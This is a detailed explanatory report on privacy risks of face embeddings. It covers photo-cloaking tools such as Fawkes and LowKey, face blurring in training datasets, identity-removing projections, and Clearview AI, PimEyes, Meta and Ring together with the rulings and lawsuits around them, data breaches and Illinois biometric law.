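A face login has to recognise its users, so its templates always contain identity information. Many other uses of photographs don't require it, such as posting holiday pictures, training a model to label dogs and bridges, or searching for duplicate documents. In these cases, people could remove the identity information, provided they can keep the other information they need.

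### Altering a photograph before posting it

Fawkes, a free program that researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2020, slightly changes a photograph's pixels before its owner posts it. The changed picture should look the same to friends but produce a misleading embedding. Fawkes is meant to protect against a company that collects named photographs from the web into a gallery and later searches that gallery with a new picture, perhaps from a street camera. The user can alter the photographs that go into the gallery but not the new picture.

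To protect a photograph x of Alice, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, choose a photograph x_T of someone whose embedding is very different from hers. They then search for a change δ that brings the two embeddings together:

$$\min_{\delta}\;d\big(\Phi(x_T),\,\Phi(x+\delta)\big)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad|\delta|<\rho$$

Here Φ is a feature extractor, d is the distance between two embeddings and ρ limits how visible the change can be. In the developers' example, the user is Gwyneth Paltrow and the other person is Patrick Dempsey. The company stores her name with an embedding close to his, so the gallery entry nearest to an unaltered photo of her belongs to someone else.

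Shan and colleagues reported that this protected people at least 95% of the time, and every time in tests on services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021) got very different results in *LowKey*. They pointed out that the earlier tests of commercial services used a gallery of only 50 images. Their own tool, LowKey, pushes the embedding as far as possible from the original instead of steering it towards another person. It does this for four face recognition models at once, which makes it more likely to mislead a model that LowKey's developers have never seen.

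They protected the gallery photographs of 100 of the 530 celebrities in the FaceScrub collection, then searched with unaltered pictures of those 100. Amazon's gallery also contained a million pictures of other people. The table shows how often the services found the right person.

| Search | No protection | Fawkes | LowKey |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon, ranked first | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, in the top 50 | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
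| Microsoft, ranked first | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

An investigator who looks through 50 candidates would hardly have noticed that anyone was using the original version of Fawkes. Its developers released a stronger one in April 2021.

### Photographs that can't be protected again

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, object that both tools make the user choose the alteration before posting, while the company can save the picture and choose its model years later. A face changes little in ten years, so the alteration has to mislead every future model as well as the current ones.

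The researchers tested this on FaceScrub with 20 people, protecting one at a time, and measured how often a search with an unaltered picture gave the wrong name. This error rate was 100% for the new version of Fawkes against the model it was designed to mislead, but this version failed against MagFace, a face recognition model published in March 2021. LowKey worked against MagFace but failed against a version of CLIP that the researchers had fine-tuned on faces.

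These two results show that the tools can fail against models the tools' developers didn't plan for, which would include future ones. They are weaker evidence than they seem that protection fades over time, because MagFace is slightly older than the new Fawkes, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. A separate test, on objects rather than faces, measures the effect of time more directly. Alterations designed to mislead four leading image classifiers of 2015 worked well on models of that period but had almost no effect on later ones.

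A company can counter the public tool now by running it on its own photographs and training a model to give the altered and unaltered versions similar embeddings. Before this training, one model misnamed people protected by the tool 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for everyone else. Afterwards, it did no worse on protected people than on the average person. The company could also keep its most accurate model and use the resistant one only when the first model's confidence is low, which happened for fewer than 2% of unaltered pictures. Another network could tell altered photographs from unaltered ones with 99.8% precision, so using the tool may attract attention.

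Old photographs are an even bigger problem because the search picks the closest picture, so one unaltered photograph in the gallery can be enough to identify someone. When half of a person's pictures had the original Fawkes alteration and half had the new one, the error rate was only 6%, although the new version alone had defeated that model completely. A company could also search only photographs posted before such tools existed.

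The experiments used curated collections and protected one person at a time, which may have made the company's task easier than it would be in practice. But the pictures were already cropped and aligned, which helped the user, because the alteration didn't have to survive a company's unknown processing. The argument also depends on the company having kept the photographs. If it had deleted them and stored only the misleading embeddings, a better model would have no photographs to process. Companies have good reasons to keep photographs, though, and a user can't check whether a company has kept them.

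### The case for imperfect protection

When Fawkes came out, one of its developers, Ben Zhao, told the university news site UChicago CS that he expected some short-term countermeasures but a significant long-term role for such tools. Four of the developers were more cautious in a survey, *SoK* (2021). They accept that no existing tool gives strong protection against face recognition that keeps changing, and that a company may eventually defeat these tools if it keeps adapting.

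They still consider altering gallery photographs promising, because someone who did it consistently could corrupt all the data a company holds on their face. They also suggest that adding altered photographs could gradually disguise a person whose unaltered pictures are already online. This might work against a system that averages all of a person's pictures, but it is unlikely to work against one that looks for the closest match, as the mixed Fawkes test showed.

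The same laboratory later faced a similar objection to Glaze, its tool for protecting artists' work from image generators. On the Glaze website, the laboratory rejects the view that imperfect protection is worse than none, and compares such tools with virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters, which are useful even though they can't guarantee protection against future attacks. The comparison doesn't fit face photographs very well, because updating a virus scanner protects the computer from then on, while updating Fawkes can't protect a picture that a company has already copied.

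Whether an imperfect tool helps depends partly on what its user would otherwise have done. Someone who would have posted the pictures anyway loses little by altering them, and may avoid recognition by a company that takes no countermeasures. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worry about cautious people who would have posted nothing, but now post pictures because they trust the tool.

More recent work hasn't resolved this objection. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, survey protective changes to images and find that researchers still test most of them against opponents who adapt little or not at all. They also argue that small alterations will continue to mislead neural networks, because a decade of new designs hasn't removed the weakness. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues likewise expect that a new tool could mislead CLIP. Such a tool would help only with photographs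 posted after its release. *DivTrackee versus DynTracker* (2025) proposes more varied alterations as a defence against recognition systems that change over time.

### Taking faces out of training data

Most people in training sets never had the chance to alter their photographs. In *Large Datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) argue against collecting such photographs on privacy grounds. Their main example is ImageNet, a set of 14 million labelled web images that researchers have used to train and compare models for more than a decade. They list six large image collections, including ImageNet, and report that none of the images in any of them were obtained with consent. Some collectors relied on Creative Commons licences, but these cover copyright, not the consent of the people pictured.

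Prabhu and Birhane also used face search engines to find the real identities of people in ImageNet. Many of the pictures came from categories such as "bikini" and included women photographed on beaches without their consent. The people they identified included teachers, medical professionals and professors. Prabhu and Birhane published no counts or locations because they feared drawing more attention to the images.

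This kind of exposure comes from the pictures themselves, whether or not anyone trains a model on them. Blurring the faces largely prevents it and seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021), Kaiyu Yang and colleagues hid the faces in ImageNet's standard 1,000-category version and retrained several networks. Accuracy fell by at most about one percentage point, which makes sense because few of the categories are about people. Yuki Asano and colleagues went further in 2021 with PASS, a collection of about 1.4 million images that contains no people. Networks trained on PASS without labels transferred to new tasks about as well as networks trained on ImageNet, even to tasks such as estimating a person's pose.

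Larger collections depend on software to find the faces. CommonPool, introduced in *DataComp* (2023), has 12.8 billion captioned web images for training models like CLIP. Its download program blurs every face a detector has found, and *DataComp* reports that blurring has a negligible effect on the accuracy of the trained models. On a test sample of 3,293 images, the detector found 90.5% of the faces, and Amazon's commercial detector found 93.8%.

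Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, audited a random 0.1% of the collection and estimated that the blurring misses at least 100 million images of real human faces. That is under 1% of all the images, but most images contain no face. The detector had found the central face in every picture in FairFace, a dataset of face photographs, so good results on clear portraits don't reliably predict performance on web images.

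The blurring is also optional. CommonPool is a list of web addresses from which each user downloads the original pictures, and a setting turns the blurring off. The list includes the position of every detected face, which would help anyone who wants to extract the faces. By the time of the audit, users had downloaded the DataComp collections, including CommonPool, more than two million times. Hong and colleagues also found passports, credit cards and an estimated 136,000 or more CVs, which would be unsafe to publish even with the faces blurred.

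### Whether blurring stops a model learning identities

If blurring hides a face completely, a model can't use that picture to link the face to the name in the caption. Blurring should therefore make it harder for a CLIP-like model to name people and weaken the identity inference attack that relies on this ability.

The missed faces limit the benefit. If the detector misses 9.5% of faces at random, it has a 63% chance of missing someone's face in at least one of ten photographs. In the controlled experiment by Hintersdorf and colleagues, the attack detected about a quarter of people from a single photograph in one model. The risk may be lower, because detectors probably miss small or turned faces more often than clear portraits. A model could also link a name with someone's hair, clothes or usual surroundings, unless the collection's owner removes the names from the captions.

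Blurring has a weaker effect on face matching, because a model that learned about faces from other people's pictures can still match a given person's. According to Hong and colleagues, models trained on the blurred CommonPool still classify people by race and gender much better than chance. CommonPool's creators suspect that the models use cues outside the face, or faces that the detector missed.

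Hong and colleagues didn't test whether such models can also identify people. DINOv2's developers blurred the faces in its web images, and the model matches faces badly. But the blurring may have made little difference, because DINOv2 also learned without captions.

### Projecting identity out of an embedding

A firm that already has a trained model can instead remove identity information from the embeddings. George and colleagues do this with a fixed calculation called a projection. They average each person's embeddings, so that differences in pose, lighting and background tend to cancel out. Then they find the main directions in which these averages differ and remove those directions from every embedding.

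A small example shows how this works. Each list has three numbers, and the third describes the setting:

| Photograph | Before the projection | After the projection |
|---|---|---|
| Alice on a beach | (3, 4, 5) | (0, 0, 5) |
| Alice in an office | (3, 4, −5) | (0, 0, −5) |
| Bob on a beach | (−3, −4, 5) | (0, 0, 5) |
| Bob in an office | (−3, −4, −5) | (0, 0, −5) |

Alice's average is (3, 4, 0) and Bob's is (−3, −4, 0), so they differ only along the direction u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Alice's beach picture, (3, 4, 5), extends 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 units along u. The projection subtracts 5u = (3, 4, 0) and leaves (0, 0, 5). Bob's beach picture extends −5 units along u and is projected to the same point. A firm could still tell beaches from offices, but not Alice from Bob.

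With m people, let μᵢ be the average embedding of person i and μ the average of all those averages. The method puts the differences into the columns of a matrix M and uses the singular value decomposition to find the main directions:

$$M=[\mu_1-\mu,\dots,\mu_m-\mu]=U\Sigma V^\top,\qquad P=I-U_rU_r^\top,\qquad \tilde z=\frac{Pz}{\|Pz\|}$$

U_r contains the r most important directions, P removes them, and z̃ is the cleaned embedding, rescaled to length 1. George and colleagues used data from 320 people and removed 192 of CLIP's 512 directions, 192 of DINOv3's 384 and 256 of DINOv2's 768.

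The firm needs labelled photographs only once, to calculate the matrix P. It then multiplies each embedding by P, which takes less than a millisecond, and it can clean old embeddings without the original photographs. Unlike most protected face templates, the cleaned embeddings have no key that could be stolen. But the protection works only if the firm deletes the uncleaned embeddings, and anyone who has the photographs can compute new ones.

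The projection hides new people only if they differ from one another in the same directions as the people whose data was used to calculate P. Suppose Carol, who wasn't in that data, has the embedding (4, −3, 5) on a beach and (4, −3, −5) in an office. Neither has a component along u, since 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0, so the projection leaves both unchanged and a matcher can still recognise her.

### How much identity remains

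George and colleagues write that the projection reduces linear access to identity to "near-chance". They tested it with the learned-matrix matcher and the CelebA-20 and VGGFace2-20 datasets from their audit, with a target false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000. At that rate, random guessing would give a true match rate (TMR) of 0.01%. The table gives the TMR when the attacker trained on 16 photographs of each training person. "Same" and "other" indicate which of the two datasets supplied the people for the projection.

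| Model | CelebA-20, before | CelebA-20, same | CelebA-20, other | VGGFace2-20, before | VGGFace2-20, same | VGGFace2-20, other |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CLIP | 19.8% | 13.0% | 10.2% | 14.1% | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| DINOv2 | 5.7% | 4.4% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| DINOv3 | 6.8% | 2.8% | 2.5% | 5.6% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| SSCD | 9.8% | 4.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

The claim doesn't hold for CLIP on CelebA-20. Its TMR stayed between 10% and 15% in all the settings tested, at least 1,000 times the chance level. The test was small, but even if the true FMR were 5 in 10,000, CLIP's TMR would still be about 200 times chance. It was also above the target of 5% or less that George and colleagues give as an example for choosing how many directions to remove. Someone who searched 10,000 people with such an embedding would expect about one false match and could still find the right person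 at least one time in ten.

In three cases, a projection calculated on the other dataset made matching easier. Two were small increases for DINOv2 on VGGFace2-20, from 1.6% to 2.7% and from 1.5% to 2.0%. The third was a large increase in CLIP's TMR on VGGFace2-20, from 3.5% to 13.0%, when the attacker trained on one photograph per person.

Some of this may be noise. In a separate test of how many directions to remove, George and colleagues report a remaining TMR of 3.5% for CLIP on CelebA-20, rather than 13.0%. Even the lower figure is 350 times chance. The projection clearly reduces linear matching in most cases, often by more than half, but a firm couldn't rely on it to make CLIP embeddings anonymous.

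George and colleagues also argue that identity occupies nearly the same directions in both datasets, because the best-aligned directions of the two projections have a cosine above 0.99. This is weak evidence, because each projection covers 192 of 512 dimensions, more than a third of the space, and even two random projections of that size would have a largest cosine of about 0.97.

### What the embeddings are still good for

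The projection is useful only if it keeps the information the firm needs. To test this, George and colleagues calculated it from faces, then used the cleaned embeddings to classify ImageNet pictures. They compared it with LEACE, a method that Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023 for removing a chosen concept from embeddings. LEACE also works from averages, but it removes every difference between them that a linear method could use. It accounts for how the embeddings vary in each direction so that it changes them as little as possible.

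The table shows accuracy as a percentage of the original embeddings' accuracy. One test compared each picture with its nearest labelled examples, and the other used a trained linear classifier.

| Model | Projection, nearest examples | Projection, linear classifier | LEACE, nearest examples | LEACE, linear classifier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CLIP | 98.3% | 100.7% | 98.5% | 105.6% |
| DINOv2 | 100.1% | 99.2% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
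| DINOv3 | 97.3% | 93.5% | 97.4% | 93.4% |
| SSCD | 85.4% | 83.3% | 85.7% | 82.6% |

The two methods preserve accuracy about equally well. SSCD loses the most, but it kept 95% of its performance with either method at detecting copied images, the task it was built for. CLIP's 105.6% probably reflects how the classifiers were trained rather than an improvement, since removing information can't normally help the best possible linear classifier.

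George and colleagues compared only how much accuracy the two methods preserve, not how much identity information remains, so their results give no reason to prefer either method for privacy. The researchers left traits such as age and sex to future work, so a firm shouldn't assume that the projection hides them.

### Why a linear guarantee doesn't cover other methods

Both methods make people's average embeddings equal, at least in the directions they remove. If two people have the same average embedding, a linear classifier gives them the same average score, whatever its weights. Other kinds of classifier can use patterns that the averages don't show.

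Suppose Alice's two photographs give the embeddings (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while Bob's give (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each person's average is (0, 0), so the projection has no difference to remove. No weighted sum of the two numbers can put both of Alice's photographs on one side of a threshold and both of Bob's on the other. But multiplying the two numbers separates them, giving 1 for each of Alice's photographs and −1 for each of Bob's. A neural network can easily learn such a rule.

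George and colleagues also tested a small neural network. On CelebA-20, the projection reduced its TMR for CLIP from between 18% and 27% to between 0.5% and 1.8%. They describe this as encouraging but not a guarantee. The linear matcher still recognised 12% to 15% of same-person pairs from embeddings cleaned in the same way, so some identity information must have remained. The network may have failed to find it only because photographs of 320 people were too few to train it.

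## What deployed systems, investigations and data breaches show

Laboratory tests measure what someone could do with an embedding, but evidence of actual use comes from court records, regulators' decisions, journalism and companies' own publicity. A tribunal's findings after a witness has been cross-examined deserve more trust than the claims on a sales page or in a newly filed lawsuit.

### How Clearview AI built its gallery

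Clearview AI, a New York company, runs a search engine for faces. The most detailed public description of the system is in the First-tier Tribunal's *Clearview AI Inc v The Information Commissioner* (2023), a British ruling on the company's appeal against a fine. A higher tribunal later set the decision aside, but on a point of law unrelated to how the system works.

Clearview's software visits public web pages and copies the pictures it finds, along with each page's address and, for social media, the name and description on the profile. It discards pictures without faces. A face recognition model then computes an embedding of each face in the remaining pictures. The company keeps the embeddings, the pictures and the text in separate databases that share an identifier, and it stores similar embeddings near one another to speed up searches.

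Each search returns up to 120 pictures, the most similar first, with links to the pages they came from. A coloured circle shows how close each match is. The system gives no percentage and doesn't decide whether two pictures show the same person. It keeps every picture that clients upload.

People had few ways to keep their photos out of Clearview's collection. Its software could not open password-protected pages. Many websites also publish a file stating that automated programs should stay away. Clearview's own general-purpose program followed this instruction, but programs from outside contractors did not. For technical reasons, Clearview did not collect images from TikTok or Snapchat.

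The gallery has grown quickly. The later figures in the table come from Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images*, the Austrian privacy group noyb, and Biometric Update's company profile, *Clearview AI*.

| Date | Images in the gallery |
|---|---:|
| October 2022 | over 20 billion |
| November 2023 | 40 billion |
| June 2024 | 50 billion |
| October 2025 | over 60 billion |
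| Late 2026 | over 70 billion |

All of these figures appear to come from Clearview. By these figures, it added roughly 50 million images a day in the first year and fewer than half as many a day since June 2024, whereas the tribunal received an estimate of 75 million a day. The figures count images, so they don't measure how many people the gallery covers.

Searching a gallery this large accurately requires an extremely low false match rate (FMR). NIST calculated that the leading algorithms of 2018 could reach an FMR of roughly 1 in 10 billion. Even at that rate, comparing a face with 70 billion images one by one would produce about seven false matches on average. The tribunal noted that Clearview's algorithm scored above 99% in a NIST test, but we can't estimate errors on this scale from an accuracy figure without an FMR.

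ID Tech Wire's *Clearview AI*, a page of news summaries, mentions a case in which some search results showed a different man and his family. Those pictures reportedly ended up in the wrong person's entries in internal US Department of Homeland Security databases. The account is second-hand and too brief to show whether the decisive mistake came from the software or its users.

### What clients learn, and who the clients are

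The tribunal saw examples of successful searches, in which a client could use the pictures and linked pages to infer someone's name, partner, associates, occupation and whereabouts, whether they had children and whether the police had ever arrested them. The tribunal emphasised that the client, not the software, draws these conclusions, and that a single picture would rarely support all of them. Someone with time and the right search terms could find the same information by hand, but embeddings let them start with only a face.

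Clearview's training sessions, which ended in June 2022, also covered alerts that tell a client when a new picture of a particular person enters the gallery. The company's general counsel testified that few clients used such functions. Still, alerts allow a client to track someone over time as well as identify them once.

Clearview's gallery has kept growing, while its customers have changed. They originally included private companies, such as the department store chain Macy's, that wanted to identify people in surveillance footage, according to a US appeals court ruling published as FindLaw's *In re Clearview AI* (2026). The court found that the customers now include only government agencies and their contractors. The plaintiffs also allege that Clearview gave access to political allies, including members of Congress.

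Police forces had run two million Clearview AI searches by June 2024, up from one million in March 2023, according to the company's chief executive. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported ICE contracts with Clearview AI for facial recognition technology* lists a $9.2 million contract that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement signed in September 2025. ID Tech Wire reports that US Customs and Border Protection signed an agreement with the company in February 2026 that covers "tactical targeting".

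The same embeddings can serve a shop, a police force or a border agency. The limits on their use come from the company's policy and its legal settlements, and both can change after the pictures are in the gallery.

### The rulings against Clearview

European regulators have repeatedly ruled against Clearview AI. Fines from four countries total nearly €100 million, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). The table lists the decisions discussed here.

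| Country and date | Decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| UK, May 2022 | Fine of £7.5 million and an enforcement notice | Three rounds of appeal about whether the regulator had jurisdiction |
| France, October 2022 | Fine of €20 million, with €100,000 a day for not complying | A further penalty for failing to comply |
| Austria, May 2023 | Order to erase the complainant's data | A criminal complaint by noyb in October 2025 |
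| Netherlands, May 2024 | Fine of €30.5 million and four orders | Clearview called the decision unenforceable |

The Dutch regulator objected to Clearview's embeddings as well as its copying of photographs. It found that Clearview had no legal basis for processing people's data, unlawfully processed biometric data, failed to inform people and did not answer two access requests, according to the regulator's summary on the website of the EDPB, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators. The regulator compared the codes computed from faces to fingerprints, according to Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO*.

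Clearview rejects these decisions. Its chief legal officer told the Associated Press that the Dutch decision was unlawful, according to Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024). The Dutch regulator said the company had not objected to the decision and so could not appeal against the fine. In France, the chief executive argued that EU privacy law doesn't apply to a company with no clients or premises there. Biometric Update's *Clearview denies jurisdiction of French regulator in response to €20M fine* also quotes him as saying that it's impossible to tell from a public photograph whether someone is French. If so, Clearview can't readily delete French people's faces, and the regulator can't readily check that it has.

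The Austrian order was a narrow remedy. The EDPB's *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023) records an instruction to erase one complainant's data from a database that then reportedly held over 30 billion images. According to noyb, the company ignores Europe's fines and bans because nobody enforces them. The group has filed a criminal complaint to try to change this by making Clearview's managers personally liable, with jail as a possible penalty. The complaint has not yet led to a finding.

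The British case has gone furthest, but the courts have not yet decided whether Clearview broke the law. The First-tier Tribunal ruled in 2023 that the regulator, the Information Commissioner, had no jurisdiction because the company's clients were foreign law enforcement and security agencies. The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025 (*The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc*, 2025). It held that automatically collecting, sorting and storing data can count as monitoring people's behaviour even if no human is watching, provided someone may later use the data to profile them. The ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) reports that Clearview received permission to appeal in December 2025.

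The Court of Appeal listed the case for 19 to 21 October 2026. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports that Clearview denies monitoring behaviour and argues that an order to delete data could end its business. If Clearview is right about the effect of a deletion order, the order matters much more than the fine. The company also argues that work for foreign states falls outside British privacy law. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, reports that Privacy International, a charity that intervened, maintains that only the states themselves can claim such an exemption. No judgment seems to have appeared by early December. If the Commissioner wins, the case returns to the First-tier Tribunal, which must examine the alleged violations for the first time.

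In the United States, a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union permanently bars Clearview from giving private parties access except as Illinois's biometric privacy law allows. Clearview also blocked pictures whose location data place them in Illinois, and stopped computing embeddings from images at web addresses that contain words such as "Chicago". Clearview estimates that only about 2% of its images carry location data, so blocking pictures by location can't protect many Illinois residents.

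Clearview could not afford a large cash payment, so the settlement of a separate class action promised the people in its gallery the value of a 23% stake in the company, about $52 million at its January 2024 valuation. The settlement placed no new limits on the business. In July 2026, the appeals court threw it out, only because nobody had represented the people outside four favoured states, who would have received a tenth of what Illinois residents got. The judges accepted both the stake and the absence of new limits, so a revised settlement could leave the gallery unchanged.

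The judges also noted that the plaintiffs do not accuse Clearview of hacking or trickery, only of copying and analysing photographs that were already public. The company's strongest argument is that the photographs were public. Its critics reply that people who post a picture for friends or colleagues don't expect others to use it to find everything else about them, and couldn't tell from the picture that this was possible.

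### PimEyes, a face search engine open to anyone

Unlike Clearview, PimEyes does not restrict who may search, and describes itself as "available for everyone". PimEyes' *Face Recognition Search Engine and Reverse Image Search* advertises searches of billions of images as a way for people to find and protect their own pictures. It also claims "99.5% search accuracy" without reporting an FMR or a test set, so readers cannot interpret the figure.

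*Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* (Koever, 2026) reports that the service compares an uploaded face with templates of billions of faces from the web, and that a subscription in Germany allows up to 75 searches a day. The results link to the pages where the pictures appeared, and these pages often include the person's name or workplace. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, warns that such a service invites stalking and intimidation.

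Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. Koever thinks PimEyes very likely relies on this practice. As of October 2026, no regulator had confirmed this, and the service was still online. Germany named an authority to enforce the ban only in summer 2026. That authority had received one complaint about PimEyes and would not say whether it was investigating.

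Having only one complaint is poor evidence that few people object, because people receive no notice that their faces are in the database and would normally never find out if a stranger searched for them.

### Deleted templates and surviving photographs

A social network already has photographs with names attached, whereas Clearview and PimEyes had to collect theirs. Facebook used face recognition for years to suggest who appeared in its users' pictures. Lawsuits over that practice ended in a $650 million settlement, one of several that the appeals court listed for comparison in Clearview's case. In November 2021, Facebook announced that it would shut the system down and delete the templates of more than a billion people.

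Deleting the templates protected against some of the risks, since a thief could no longer steal them and an employee could no longer search them. But the announcement did not cover the photographs people had posted, so the company kept what it would need to make new templates. A template is only a few kilobytes, and a feature extractor can recompute it in a moment, so the protection lasts only as long as the company chooses not to do that.

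A lawsuit reported in September 2026 alleges that Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, has since used those photographs again. The plaintiffs accuse it of extracting biometric information from Facebook and Instagram pictures for a face recognition system intended for its smart glasses (Kimery, 2026, *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses*). The allegation could describe two different practices.

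Meta might have used the photographs to train a feature extractor. The glasses could then recognise faces better, including those of people who have never used Facebook, but they would not contain a list of the people in the photographs. Or Meta might have computed templates and stored them with names as a gallery. Someone wearing the glasses could then learn a passer-by's name, which would largely undo the deletion of 2021. Outsiders can't easily distinguish these two uses, so the answer would have to come from the company's records. The name-guessing test by Hintersdorf and colleagues wouldn't help, since it works only on models trained on text as well as pictures.

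### People who never enrolled

Face recognition in doorbell cameras raises a privacy problem even when the owner behaves well, because the software also processes the faces of visitors who haven't agreed to it. Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, offers a feature called Familiar Faces that recognises regular visitors. Suppose a household enrols five relatives and a courier comes to the door. Software of this kind has to embed the courier's face and compare it with all five templates to find out that the courier isn't one of the relatives.

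The courier loses little privacy if the system discards their embedding at once. If the system keeps it, the courier's visits can be linked to one another, and possibly to visits at other doors if the company compares data from different homes.

Amazon and Ring want a lawsuit over the Familiar Faces feature dismissed, partly because, they argue, the plaintiffs have not shown that their own faces were processed (Kimery, 2026, *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit*). They also argue that the plaintiffs can't use broader state laws to create biometric claims that lawmakers didn't authorise. A similar suit from June 2026 alleges that Google's Nest cameras store the "faceprints" of passers-by without their consent (Law360, *Google Faces Privacy Suit Over Nest Cam's Face Detection*).

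The demand for proof is reasonable in a lawsuit, but a passer-by would find it hard to meet. A doorbell looks the same whether or not its owner has switched on face recognition, and only the owner or the company can check what it recorded. Dismissing the case for lack of proof would not establish whether Ring computes or keeps strangers' embeddings.

### Breaches of face data

*9 million images of people's faces exposed by reverse lookup service* (Arntz, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a security researcher found an exposed database containing nine million images belonging to ClarityCheck, a people-search service. According to *9 millions de photos exposées* (Bada, 2026), the 450 gigabytes of face pictures were stored without a password, and the storage address was in the code of a website that promised "private and secure" searches.

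The size of the data is consistent with photographs, at about 50 kilobytes per image. Nine million templates of 1,600 bytes each, the size NIST measured for the best algorithm of 2018, would take up only about 14 gigabytes. Anyone who found the address could have copied the pictures, but the discovery doesn't show whether anyone did.

Two older cases exposed different kinds of data. In 2019, attackers broke into the network of a subcontractor on a face recognition trial for US Customs and Border Protection. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security later reported that the breach compromised about 184,000 photographs of travellers, at least 19 of which appeared on the dark web. The same year, researchers for the review site vpnMentor found an unprotected database belonging to BioStar 2, a system that controls entry to buildings. They reported that it contained fingerprint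 records, pictures of users and "facial recognition information", which may well mean templates.

A leak of photographs exposes people to nearly everything that a leak of templates would, because anyone can compute embeddings from the pictures with ArcFace. The photographs also show people's faces and surroundings, so a thief doesn't need to reconstruct anything. Stolen templates matter most when they leak without the photographs, which can happen because some operators delete their photographs and others, like Clearview, store the two separately.

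The First-tier Tribunal accepted that Clearview's embeddings would be useless elsewhere, and that nobody could feed them into another system to get a picture of the face. It heard about the technology from Clearview's general counsel, a lawyer with no qualifications in computing, and the Commissioner called no oral evidence. The finding is fair if a thief has only the embeddings, but too strong if the thief can also run Clearview's model or has a few hundred of the matching photographs. That thief could probably translate the rest of the stolen embeddings with a linear map, as McNeely-White and colleagues did with models they had never seen.

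### Why stolen templates would leave few traces

Nobody is known to have used stolen templates to rebuild a face or link two databases in any of these three incidents. This is only weak evidence that thieves don't do so, because at most one of the incidents involved face templates.

An attack would also be hard to notice. Thieves who have copied the templates can work on their own computers, where the operator has no logs. Someone whose stalker found them through a stolen template would probably suspect a social media post or a leaked address first. The people who discover an exposed database can list what was in it but can't trace every copy. Arrests or extortion attempts would probably have revealed a large criminal trade in reconstructed faces by now, but they might not have revealed occasional use against individuals.

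The record is much clearer about services that use embeddings openly. No group of people could compare a face with 70 billion pictures, so whatever harm Clearview's searches do depends on its embeddings. Counting the cases is harder. The total of two million police searches doesn't show how many, if any, found a dangerous suspect, found nothing or led officers to the wrong person, or how often the police would have found the same person anyway. All the services and lawsuits described here concern face recognition, so they provide no evidence about harm from the embeddings of general-purpose models such as CLIP.

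Some of the missing data exist on Clearview's servers. The First-tier Tribunal found that the servers retain the results of clients' searches, although the company has chosen not to have access to them. An auditor who compared those results with the outcomes of the investigations could estimate how often a match led to the right person rather than someone else.

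## How courts and regulators treat face embeddings, and what researchers ask of them

Legal disputes about face embeddings usually start with whether a list of numbers computed from a face counts as biometric or personal data, because privacy laws protect only some kinds of information about people's bodies. In Illinois, several courts have looked at whether the numbers can identify someone. Under EU law, what the holder intends to use them for also matters, while under one US federal order, only their source mattered.

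### What Illinois law covers

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act, or BIPA, in 2008. Most of the large American lawsuits over face recognition rely on it because it lets individuals sue. The act covers two kinds of data. A "biometric identifier" is a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint or a "scan of hand or face geometry". "Biometric information" is anything based on such an identifier and used to identify an individual, however a company converts or stores it. The act excludes photographs.

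A company that possesses either kind of data must publish a schedule for destroying it no later than three years after its last contact with the person. Before collecting the data, the company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. A person could recover these sums for every scan until lawmakers limited each person to one recovery in 2024. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) reports that the federal appeals court for Illinois has extended this limit to cases already pending.

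Embeddings don't clearly fit these definitions. None of the 512 numbers in an ArcFace embedding measures a nose or the gap between the eyes, so a company can argue that it never scanned any "geometry". It can also argue that numbers without a name don't identify anybody.

### Numbers without a name

The second argument succeeded before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (Nelson, 2024). Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but friends had uploaded photographs of him. Facebook's software cropped and aligned each face and turned it into a string of numbers, which the company called a face signature. The software compared the signature with the stored templates of the uploader's friends who had enabled face recognition. It deleted the signature a fraction of a second after creating it, whether or not it had found a match.

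In Zellmer's lawsuit, the trial judge ruled for Facebook because the company couldn't get consent from every stranger in a photograph. The Ninth Circuit rejected that reasoning, since BIPA protects people whether or not they are customers. It still ruled for Facebook because an "identifier" must be able to identify someone, and a Facebook product manager had declared that nobody could reverse-engineer a face signature and that non-users were anonymous to the company. Zellmer's lawyers argued that a signature could predict age and gender. The judges replied that knowing someone's gender only halves the pool of candidates, and noted that the software had once matched Zellmer to a woman.

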